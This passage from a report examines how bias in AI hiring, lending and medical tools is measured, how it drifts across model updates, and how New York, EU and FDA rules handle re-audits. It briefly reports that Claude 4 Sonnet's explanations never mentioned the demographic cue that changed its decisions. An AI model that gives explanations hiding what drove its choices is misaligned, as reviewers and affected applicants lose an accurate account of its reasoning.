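Botelho and Wang call this behaviour "symbolic compliance", meaning that the model suppresses obvious discrimination without changing how it judges the pitches. That interpretation is open to question, because a fair model shouldn't make minority founders more likely to win than anyone else when the pitches are identical, and keeping them out of last place is itself a small bias in their favour. The finding supports measuring the outcome that matters to applicants more than it supports concluding that GPT treats minority founders unfairly. The study also covers only startup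 pitches and one company's models, so a hiring tool may behave differently.

Discrimination can also move to a stage that nobody is measuring. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes a study of ride-hailing by Mejia and Parker (2021). Earlier research had found that drivers discriminated when choosing which requests to accept. After the platforms changed what drivers could see when deciding, Mejia and Parker found no discrimination in which requests drivers accepted, but they did find it in which rides drivers later cancelled. Similarly, an audit of a hiring tool might find equal scores but miss unequal treatment in which applicants hear back.

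### Cues that a name swap leaves out

A test that changes only a candidate's name holds their education, hobbies and way of writing constant, but a model can react to those too. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that older language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect, such as matching speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. This kind of test compares the same message in two dialects without mentioning race. Swapping only names would miss the effect because the wording stays the same.

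The 2024 result covers models that are now outdated. Newer models' preference for Black-sounding names doesn't show that the dialect bias has gone, since a model could favour those names and still mark down writing in the dialect. Wang and colleagues say gaps in alignment data could plausibly also cause uneven treatment of language varieties, but they didn't test this.

Karvonen and Marks tested a different indirect cue on models from 2024 and 2025. They removed names from CVs and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompt included the Meta description, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Removing names from CVs, a common precaution, therefore isn't enough to prevent a model from responding to race.

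A college can signal prestige as well as race, so the researchers examined the models' internal activity. Using separate examples that differed in race or gender, they calculated the average difference in that activity between the groups. They then shifted the activity for each applicant along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. This sharply reduced the gap between colleges, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race. Across all the tests, the method kept gaps below 2.5 percentage points and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. An employer that uses a model through an API normally can't apply the method, because it requires access to the model's internals.

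### People decide what to do with the output

In many organisations, the system only makes a recommendation. The effect on applicants then depends on how often people follow it. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants, and recruiters who ignore the recommendation select half of each group:

| How often recruiters follow the tool | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
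|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 90% of the time | 59% | 41% | 0.69 |
| 50% of the time | 55% | 45% | 0.82 |

Recruiters can also introduce bias when they act on a fair tool's recommendations. If the tool recommends half of the white applicants and half of the Black applicants, and recruiters interview 90% of the recommended white applicants but only 70% of the recommended Black applicants, the tool's impact ratio is 1.00 but the ratio for interviews is 0.78.

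The hospital data give some evidence of how much doctors correct for bias in an algorithm's scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those in the care programme. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from those with the same scores, and 26.9% if the programme had chosen the patients whom an algorithm expected to have the most chronic conditions. The doctors therefore corrected only a small part of the problem, even though they could see information from patients' records. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected who enrolled, so the doctors' judgement may not fully explain the result.

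In a 2025 hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues (not the team that audited pymetrics), the 528 participants followed biased AI recommendations up to 90% of the time. That was the highest rate, not the average, and participants didn't have to work with the candidates they chose. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that human review alone will make a biased tool safe.

Reading the model's explanation may not help much either. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning that commercial models gave when their decisions showed a significant gap. They also looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic cue changed. None of its explanations acknowledged the cue, so a recruiter reading them one at a time would not have noticed a problem.

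Some organisations ask a model to check a person's judgement. When Botelho and Wang gave GPT pitches along with simulated human evaluations, it corrected bias more readily when the evaluation referred openly to the founder's identity than when the bias was phrased as an ordinary business criticism. Its corrections were limited even when the bias was open. A model may therefore be less likely to correct a recruiter who writes that a candidate "lacks polish" than one who objects to the candidate's sex.

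### A narrow test can still catch a gross failure

Simple tests are still useful. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. A basic comparison of groups would have given both a chance to notice a large disparity.

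Name swaps are also cheap and easy to repeat. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* compared more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each of 14 models. It detected a gap of only 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names in OpenAI's 2023 model, and found that models from 2024 onwards either had no racial gap or favoured Black names by up to 3 points. An employer that found a gap of 10 points this way would have good reason to stop and investigate before paying for a more realistic trial.

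A clean result is less informative, because the flaw may lie in something the test held constant. An employer can learn more by running the tool on its own applicants for a while without acting on the output, as Amsterdam did with its first model. That trial exposed a serious bias before the model could harm anyone. It didn't show how the retrained version would treat new applicants. The city learned that only because it kept counting wrongful flags after the pilot began.

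## Does measured bias stay the same when a model is updated?

Measured bias often changes when a company updates a model. Researchers who repeated the same test on successive models mostly found the same kinds of bias, but stronger or weaker, and newer models weren't reliably fairer than older ones. Results can also change without an announced update, or when the model stays the same but the people it assesses change.

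### Two kinds of drift

A company that rents a language model requests it by its model identifier, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14". Facchini distinguishes two ways in which the answers under one identifier can change:

- Version drift: the model stays the same, but the model provider changes how it serves the model, for example through new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model with a new safety filter and the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.
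- Product drift: the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the identifier. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In both examples, the deployer's software can keep requesting the same name. Either kind of drift can end an audit's temporal validity, the period during which its result still accurately describes the system in use. New York's law effectively treats this period as one year.

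Earlier research on drift had mixed results. Facchini cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code very differently in March and June 2023. Another team tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in managerial decisions and found its answers largely consistent between an early and a late version. A model's biases therefore don't necessarily change when its skills do.

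### One startup pitch, thirteen months

Facchini tested drift directly by giving models the same task in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. The prompt told the model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a language-learning tool, and decide whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name, the matching pronouns and the university varied.

The study combined 36 names, covering two genders and six origin groups, with six universities. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua represented elite education, and the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology represented non-elite. Each run presented all 216 combinations to a model 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls. The whole study took 248,400 calls.

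The main measure was the "elite premium", the extra money that founders from elite universities received. Facchini chose it because it is large enough for changes to stand out from random variation. Elite education isn't a protected attribute, and an investor might have sound economic reasons to value it, so the study is better evidence about how long a measurement stays valid than about unlawful discrimination. The study also measured the effects of gender and origin, but with few names for each origin group.

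The first audit was hard to repeat. By September 2026, Google and Mistral had retired the models Facchini tested in 2025, after giving three to four months' notice. Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model, had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way.

### The same identifier a year later

Facchini reports the effects as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the amounts typically vary:

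```
d = (average amount for elite founders − average for other founders)
    / standard deviation of the amounts
```

In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so the effect size d was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The table lists all nine effects, with negative numbers for penalties. The p-values are for the change between September 2025 and September 2026.

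| Effect on the amount invested | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | p, by call | p, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| French name (compared with white American) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | <0.001 | 0.131 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.094 | 0.790 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.247 | 1.000 |
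| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.294 | 1.000 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| University in China (compared with the US) | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| University in the UK | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.049 | 0.609 |

A joint test of all nine effects found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would turn up about once in 200 comparisons. The evidence for a change in any single effect is much weaker, and none of the changes in the table's last column is significant after the Holm correction for multiple tests, which is included in the p-values shown. The joint test can still find a change because it combines the evidence from several moderate ones.

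The two columns of p-values differ in what they treat as the sample. The analysis by call counts each of the 5,400 answers as separate evidence, and can establish that the model now treats these 36 names differently. The analysis by name uses the names as the sample, and tests whether the change would probably appear with other names too. Asking a model 150 times about Marie Martin gives a precise estimate of how it treats her, but little information about other French founders. The French result is based on only six French and six white American names.

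In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to rate patients' pain. One model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. Most of the difference came from one of the two names used for white men, Greg Baker, who averaged 7.67 out of 10, while the other 15 names averaged between 7.73 and 7.83. The gap is tiny and the researchers didn't test it formally, but if Greg Baker had been the only name used for white men, it could have been mistaken for a racial pattern.

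The name-level test is stricter than it needs to be for the elite premium, because every name in Facchini's study appears with both kinds of university. An employer that repeated this audit with the same names could fairly report that the premium had shrunk by about a fifth. A regulator would have good evidence that something had changed but couldn't say from it which effects would change for founders in general.

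A high p-value doesn't show that an effect stayed the same. Facchini's follow-up tests ruled out a change of 0.20 or more for the effects of elite education, gender, Latinx and Roma names, and British universities, but not for the other four effects.

The cause of the change is also uncertain. The prompt files from 2025 and 2026 are identical, so the wording can't explain it. But in 2025 Facchini's software didn't save the model name returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage records no longer go back that far, so only the saved code shows which model it called. Even complete records might not distinguish version drift from a silent replacement of the model. Facchini claims only that the same model identifier returned different answers, and this part of the study covers only one identifier.

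### The bias in successor models

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with its provider's newer one. The 16 runs on the original pitch include repeats and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had no predecessor in the study. In every run, the elite premium was positive (d between 0.17 and 0.88) and women received more than men on average.

The sizes and patterns of the effects were less stable. In all four pairs, the nine effects differed between the original model and its successor in a joint test.

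| Original and successor | d, original | d, successor | Premium, original | Premium, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 | 0.34 | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 0.42 | 0.41 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and V4-Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | 0.23 | 0.51 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

Whether the measured bias grew can depend on the unit. For Mistral, d more than doubled even though the premium in euros fell slightly, because the standard deviation of the amounts dropped from €106,000 to €39,000 in the newer model. For OpenAI, the premium in euros nearly doubled while d hardly changed. Two audits of the same update could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one specified only d and the other only the premium in euros.

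DeepSeek's bias shrank in the amounts it gave but grew in its choice of whom to fund. Among founders who received money, the elite premium fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. The published figures imply that the old model funded about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the rest, an impact ratio of 0.89, and that the new one funded about 91% and 57%, a ratio of 0.63. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported a large improvement, while one who looked only at selection rates would have missed the bias in GPT-4.1, which funded everyone but gave different amounts.

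DeepSeek's changes in the elite and gender premiums were the only individual effects in these pairs that remained statistically significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, Facchini measured the original model a year before its successor, so the comparison mixes the effect of the new model with the effects of anything else that changed during the year. In the OpenAI pair, the gap depended on when the original was measured. The successor's premium was €12,021 higher than GPT-4.1's measured on the same day, but only €8,037 higher than GPT-4.1's measured a year earlier.

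This makes the change harder to explain, but it may not matter to a company deciding whether it can rely on an old audit. A company that bought an audit in 2025 and moved to the successor model in 2026 needs to know the combined difference.

### Does the result depend on the pitch?

In October 2026, Facchini ran six models on six pitches, adding businesses such as delivery routing, bookkeeping and second-hand children's clothes. The elite premium passed the name-level test in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

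Across tasks, each model's largest premium was 1.6 to 2.7 times its smallest, except for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose premium changed sign. GPT-4.1's premium in 2025 was only about 1.3 times its premium a year later. Changing the task may therefore affect a measured bias more than a year of drift does. But every model saw the pitches in the same order, so some of the variation could come from changes during the run.

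Facchini concludes that the bias is a property of the class of models, but that an audit result applies only to the date of the audit. The evidence for the elite premium is fairly strong, since it appeared across five providers and nearly every pitch. But Facchini wrote the theory after seeing the 2025 and September 2026 results, so they are a weaker test of it. The newer models also ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning where the provider allowed that, and a real investment fund might use them differently.

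Other biases may be less persistent. GPT-4.1's preference for French names had disappeared by September 2026. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that OpenAI's 2023 model preferred white names in hiring. In later models, that preference had disappeared or reversed. An auditor therefore can't assume that a bias will even keep the same direction after an update.

### Are newer models fairer?

*When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) asked 12 models to invent people and found that bias in OpenAI's models fell and then rose again. Each prompt requested 20 "diverse" profiles with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. The researchers collected 10,000 profiles per model and used a statistic called Cramér's V to measure how strongly identity traits, such as gender, predicted social ones, such as occupation. It is 0 when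 two traits have no association. They rescaled it so that values above 1 mean a very strong association.

| Model | Average association across 16 pairs of traits |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 |

The average doesn't show that some associations weakened while others strengthened. The link between gender and social class was weaker in GPT-5 than in GPT-3.5, but the link between ethnicity and interests was much stronger. Some stereotypes changed abruptly. Earlier GPT models gave about 4% of lesbian characters jobs in IT, and GPT-5 gave 22%. Model size also mattered, since GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, scored 0.71, the same as GPT-4.

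These scores count every association as bias, including any that match real populations or harm nobody. The researchers also used GPT-5, one of the models under test, to sort the answers into categories, although people checked its sorting. The study is good evidence that associations change between models, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 would treat real people worse.

Bias rose at first and then partly fell across four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used gender-neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a surgeon", to generate a total of 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with the four generations.

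| Measure | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures showing men | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Average distance from a 50–50 split, in points | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| Average shortfall of women compared with the US workforce, in points | 27.1 | 27.6 | 31.2 | 20.4 |

SDXL was the most skewed on every measure, despite being newer than two of the others. The paper's title makes the newest model, SD 3 Medium, sound slightly worse than it was. SD 3 Medium did best on two of the three measures and was almost level with the oldest model on the third. The share of teachers shown as men fell from around 80% to 45%, but the skew worsened for pilots, with the share shown as men rising from 80–88% to 98%.

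DeepFace software classified the gender of the people in the pictures. One author checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 48. Errors at that rate are unlikely to explain the larger changes, though the check was small.

### Bias can drift even if the model doesn't

These tests kept the inputs the same while the models changed, but in real use the people being assessed change too. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defined "fairness drift" as performance drifting differently across subgroups, which can happen even when the model stays the same.

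Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied this using data from about 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever a monitoring system detected that its predictions were getting worse for patients overall. This happened two to six times per model.

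| Gap between groups | Frozen model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for women and men, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Accuracy for women and men, death | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy for women and men, pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Accuracy for Black and white patients, pneumonia | Widened | Also widened |
| Calibration for women and men, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stayed about the same |

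An audit result can therefore stop being accurate even if the model doesn't change, and updating the model doesn't reliably restore it. Men had about 91% of the operations, so an update that aims to improve predictions for patients overall will mostly reflect men. In some cases, updating improved predictions more for men than for women.

A wider gap after an update doesn't always mean the model got worse, though. In the last row, the frozen model became fairer only because its predicted risks became less accurate for men. Updating the model corrected those predictions, which kept the gap from closing.

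Davis and colleagues describe their study as exploratory. They didn't correct for their many comparisons, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. They updated the models by adjusting predicted risks, a much smaller change than replacing one language model with another, so the results may not predict what happens after a replacement. They do show that a bias can change while the model stays the same.

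### The noise floor

Language models usually generate answers partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. The noise floor is how often answers change when nothing else has changed. To measure it, Young and Matthews sent identical prompts with different seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choices:

```
noise floor = pairs of answers to the same prompt that differ
              / all pairs of answers to that prompt
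```

The audit covered 24 configurations of 17 models. For each of 50 cases written by a clinician, the models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid, and at what dose. The noise floor for the pain rating ranged from 3% for one configuration of Gemma 3 to about 50% for Ministral 3.

Ministral 3's rating changes half the time when an auditor changes the patient in a case from a white man to a Black woman, and just as often when the auditor asks again about the same patient. The first result alone is therefore not evidence of bias. Across the models and decisions on those 50 cases, changing the patient's identity altered the answer only slightly more often than asking again did, by a median of 0.5 percentage points and at most 4.2.

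The comparison must also treat seeds consistently. On a separate set of six cases with race and sex stated, Ministral 3's rating changed in 35% of pairs when only the seed changed, in 5% when only the identity changed, and in about 35% when both changed. The 5% rate is lower because sharing a seed removes most of the random variation, so it does not show that identity matters less than chance.

A rate no higher than the noise floor doesn't rule out bias. Suppose a model independently recommends a strong opioid for a white patient 50% of the time and for an otherwise identical Black patient 40% of the time:

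```
answers differ between two white patients
  = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%

answers differ between a white and a Black patient
  = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%
```

The model changes its answer equally often in both comparisons despite a ten-point gap in treatment, so the auditor also has to compare the average answers. Young and Matthews compared them and found no difference that remained significant after correction across the whole study. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within one model, and all six were higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients.

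Their audit also suggests how version drift could affect decisions. They ran the same Gemma 3 weights on their own computer at 4-bit precision and through an outside provider at 16-bit precision. When the patient's race and sex were stated, the model recommended the high opioid dose for white men 6% of the time in the first setup and 31% in the second. The software and prompt format also differed, so precision may not be the cause. The gaps between patient groups didn't change detectably.

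Even so, the impact ratio could differ a lot between the two setups. If another group's rate were three percentage points lower in each, the ratio would be 0.50 in the first and 0.90 in the second. An audit of one setup is therefore a poor guide to another, even if the weights are the same.

### How much does a whole audit vary?

Random variation in single answers largely averages out over thousands of calls. With 5,400 calls per run, two audits of an unchanged model should usually produce values of d within about 0.08 of each other. Facchini repeated the original test after five weeks on the five models whose identifiers Google's redirection hadn't affected:

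| Model | Elite premium (d), Sept 14, 2026 | Elite premium (d), Oct 18, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Three models changed little. Claude's premium rose by 0.17, and the rise passed the strict name-level test. Claude chose exactly €420,000 in 28% of its answers in October, up from 5% in September. The test software and settings were the same both times, but Facchini can't rule out that Anthropic changed something.

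GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell by half, but the change didn't pass the strict test. The premium also varied within a single run, from 0.27 in the first half of the September run to 0.42 in the second. Facchini interprets the model's October result as instability rather than drift.

Both changes are larger than the 0.10 by which GPT-4.1's premium fell in a year. That premium changed by only 0.01 in five weeks, so random variation is less likely to explain its one-year decline. But GPT-4.1's treatment of women and of Latinx and Kurdish names changed about as much in five weeks as in a year. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, too few times to show how much the results normally vary. An auditor who tests a model once before an update and once after it could easily mistake that variation for an effect of the update.

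## When must a changed system be audited again?

Regulators have three main ways of deciding when a company has to test a system again. New York City requires a new audit after one year, whether or not the tool changes. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after certain changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, can approve planned changes in advance, together with the tests that each changed version must pass. None of the three deals well with a change that a model provider makes without telling the companies that use its model.

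### New York's one-year limit

New York's one-year limit covers continued use of a tool as well as first use. An employer must stop using a tool once more than a year has passed since its last audit, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Neither the slides nor the department's answers to common questions mention tools that change within the year.

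An employer whose vendor has replaced the underlying model can therefore argue that the earlier audit still counts. This argument will probably go unchallenged, because outsiders rarely learn that a model has changed.

Suppose a hiring tool runs on Google's Gemini models, and an auditor tests it on the two September dates when Facchini tested those models:

| Date | Event | Days left on the New York audit |
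|---|---|---|
| September 14, 2025 | The auditor tests the tool on Gemini 2.0 Flash | 365 |
| February 18, 2026 | Google announces that it will shut the model down | 208 |
| June 1, 2026 | Google shuts the model down | 105 |
| September 14, 2026 | The auditor tests the tool on Gemini 3.7 Flash | 365 (new audit) |
| October 8, 2026 | Google starts sending requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 341 |

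For 105 days, the employer could rely on an audit of a model that no longer existed. If the vendor switched models as soon as Google announced the shutdown, the audit would describe the wrong model for 208 days. The second audit would describe the current model for only 24 days.

The second audit could be misleading even on the day it was done. If the auditor used the past year's applications and they arrived steadily, 71% would have gone through Gemini 2.0 Flash. Suppose that model selected half of the men and half of the women, while its replacements selected half of the men but only 35% of the women. The audit's impact ratio for women would be 0.91, although the ratio since June was 0.70. Pooling two versions of a tool can hide a disparity, just as pooling two jobs can.

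The audit data can also be much older than the audit, because the law sets no limit on the data's age. An auditor could use applications from 2024 for an audit in late 2026, and the employer could rely on the result until late 2027.

A fixed deadline lets anyone check whether a new audit is due without knowing how the tool works. An annual audit can also reveal changes that nobody announced, including changes in who applies. But the employer has to pay for a new audit every year even if the tool hasn't changed.

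### The EU's "substantial modification"

The EU AI Act ties a new assessment to an event instead of a date. The event is a substantial modification, on which the EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines. Under the definition in Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market or in use is a substantial modification if it meets both of these conditions:

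- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. Schnurr also cites the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer needn't repeat tests for aspects that a change doesn't affect. This would let a vendor skip few tests after replacing the language model in a hiring tool, since the new model could affect every decision the tool makes.

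The Act sets no threshold for bias, so a change in measured bias doesn't automatically change whether a system complies. Suppose an update lowers a tool's impact ratio for women from 0.95 to 0.82. A provider that had set its own minimum at 0.80 could say that the tool still complies, but one that had chosen 0.90 could not. Either provider would have to test the updated tool to know whether it needs a new assessment.

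Schnurr works through a hiring example. A retailer buys a tool that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Several things could then change:

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, adding performance reviews and video analysis | Likely, unless the original assessment anticipated this |
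| The retailer uses the tool for all its advertised jobs | Unclear: it affects more people, but the data and functions stay the same |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications | Unclear: this looks like maintenance, but results may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using the vendor's own settings | Unclear: the risk may change without any new code or training data |
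| The vendor replaces the underlying language model, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly | It depends on whether the original assessment or the exemption for learning systems covers the change |

A vendor may also try a new model on randomly chosen users before releasing it to everyone. Schnurr notes that such a trial in a live system could count either as development or as use of a modified system. Either way, two people applying for the same job could get scores from different models, and an audit would average the two models' results.

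### Changes that the provider planned

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them during the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. This exemption could cover a tool that adjusts its weights as recruiters give feedback.

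Replacing one language model with another isn't learning in this sense. But the definition of substantial modification excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, so a vendor may be able to plan for a replacement too. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the initial assessment. A vendor could say that it will "update the underlying model from time to time", or it could list the bias tests that any new model has to pass. The vague version would save the vendor more trouble, and vendors of hiring tools assess themselves, so no outside body has to approve the wording before the tool goes on sale.

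Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose a vendor treats any fall of less than 0.05 in an impact ratio as minor, and compares each version only with the one before. Six updates that each lower the ratio for women by 0.03 would take it from 0.95 to 0.77 without a new assessment. If the vendor compared each version with the one it originally assessed, the total fall would exceed the limit at the second update.

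Schnurr suggests that the Commission could require a periodic check of whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to companies' compliance costs. Otherwise, Schnurr recommends leaving routine updates outside the rules. That would suit large software companies, and the paper appeared in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although the companies are not responsible for its contents.

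The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* (2025) lists planned guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility is divided between companies. In June 2026 Schnurr described both as still to come, and Article 96 of the Act sets no deadline for either. Schnurr wants the guidelines to include examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those that already exist for medical software. Schnurr also proposes treating a significant change in bias as a sign that a modification is substantial, possibly with a numerical threshold.

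### Who is responsible when the model provider makes the change?

A vendor that substantially modifies its hiring tool has to assess the tool again. If an employer substantially modifies the tool instead, Article 25 makes the employer the provider of the modified tool, with a provider's duties. The original vendor then has to cooperate, for example by giving the employer information and technical access.

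An employer can also become a provider by giving a general-purpose system a high-risk use. Schnurr's example is a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a rented chatbot. It is less clear whether an employer becomes a provider if HR staff merely use the company chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Nobody has done a conformity assessment of that chatbot for hiring, so there is no earlier result to compare a later version with.

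The Act is least clear about a model provider that changes a model inside someone else's system, as Google did with its October redirect. The definition of substantial modification doesn't say who has to make the change, so the redirect could count as one for a hiring tool even if the tool's vendor changed nothing. Under the Act, a third party that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider. Read literally, this could make Google the provider of a tool it knows nothing about. It seems more workable to hold the vendor responsible, since it chose to build on a model it doesn't control. Facchini reads the Act in much the same way, as requiring the vendor to monitor its system while the model provider keeps control of the model.

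The vendor may not hear about a change in time. Schnurr finds that the Act gives little guidance on how companies should notify each other of modifications, and Facchini finds no notice period in it for changes to an underlying model. The written agreement that Article 25 requires between the two companies could include a notice period. But a company can avoid the duty to cooperate with a new provider by stating clearly that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Schnurr considers it unclear whether such a company would still have to help under the separate rule on written agreements.

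Responsibility becomes harder to trace when one system uses another's output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program rates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second program uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first program's vendor retrains it on a larger group of patients, as planned. Its ratings improve for older patients, but the second program now receives ratings unlike those it was tested on, and may work less well. Patients face a different risk even though neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

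Post-market monitoring could catch some of these changes. As Facchini notes, Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its life, so the duty applies even if nobody announces a change. But to notice a growing gap between groups, a provider needs outcome data for each group, and the EU's limits on ethnicity and disability data make this harder to get. The Commission plans only a voluntary template for monitoring.

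### Approving changes in advance

The manufacturer of a medical device normally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets it ask in advance instead. It submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without another submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is guidance and not binding, describes three parts for AI devices:

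1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and how the changed device should perform.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the criteria for passing the tests in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

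FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) keeps the same three parts. The approach can cover both manual updates by engineers and models that update themselves.

The plan covers differences between groups mainly in the test data and the impact assessment. The FDA says test data should typically represent the people on whom the device will be used, in characteristics such as race, ethnicity, sex, age and severity of disease. The data should also be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), the impact assessment should cover the risk of bias from each change and from all the changes together.

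Representative data won't reveal a problem if the manufacturer looks only at the total. Suppose a company retrains software that detects skin cancer and tests it on 1,000 people with the disease, 50 of whom have dark skin. The software finds 95% of the cancers in the other 950 people but only 60% in these 50:

```
overall detection rate = (0.95 × 950 + 0.60 × 50) / 1,000 = 93%
```

The update would pass a protocol that required 90% overall, but not one that also required 85% for each skin type. The FDA reviews the protocol before the company can use it, so the agency can ask for the stricter version. A vendor of hiring software in the EU can write its own criteria without anyone else's approval. Outside review is probably the biggest advantage of the FDA's approach, and it matters more than the plan's format.

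US law also prevents a series of planned updates from gradually lowering the standard that later devices must meet. A manufacturer can often market a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not a version updated under the plan.

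Manufacturers already use these plans. The trade news site Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised them under all three of its main routes to market, and that changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA agreed on five common principles in *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023).

The same approach would be hard to apply to a hiring tool that runs on a rented language model. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that the FDA wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes. A hiring vendor can't describe a model that Google or OpenAI hasn't built yet. It could specify the tests that any replacement has to pass, but a switch to an unknown model is hardly a specific change. The vendor also can't run the tests before a change if it learns of the change only afterwards.

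### How much warning do model providers give?

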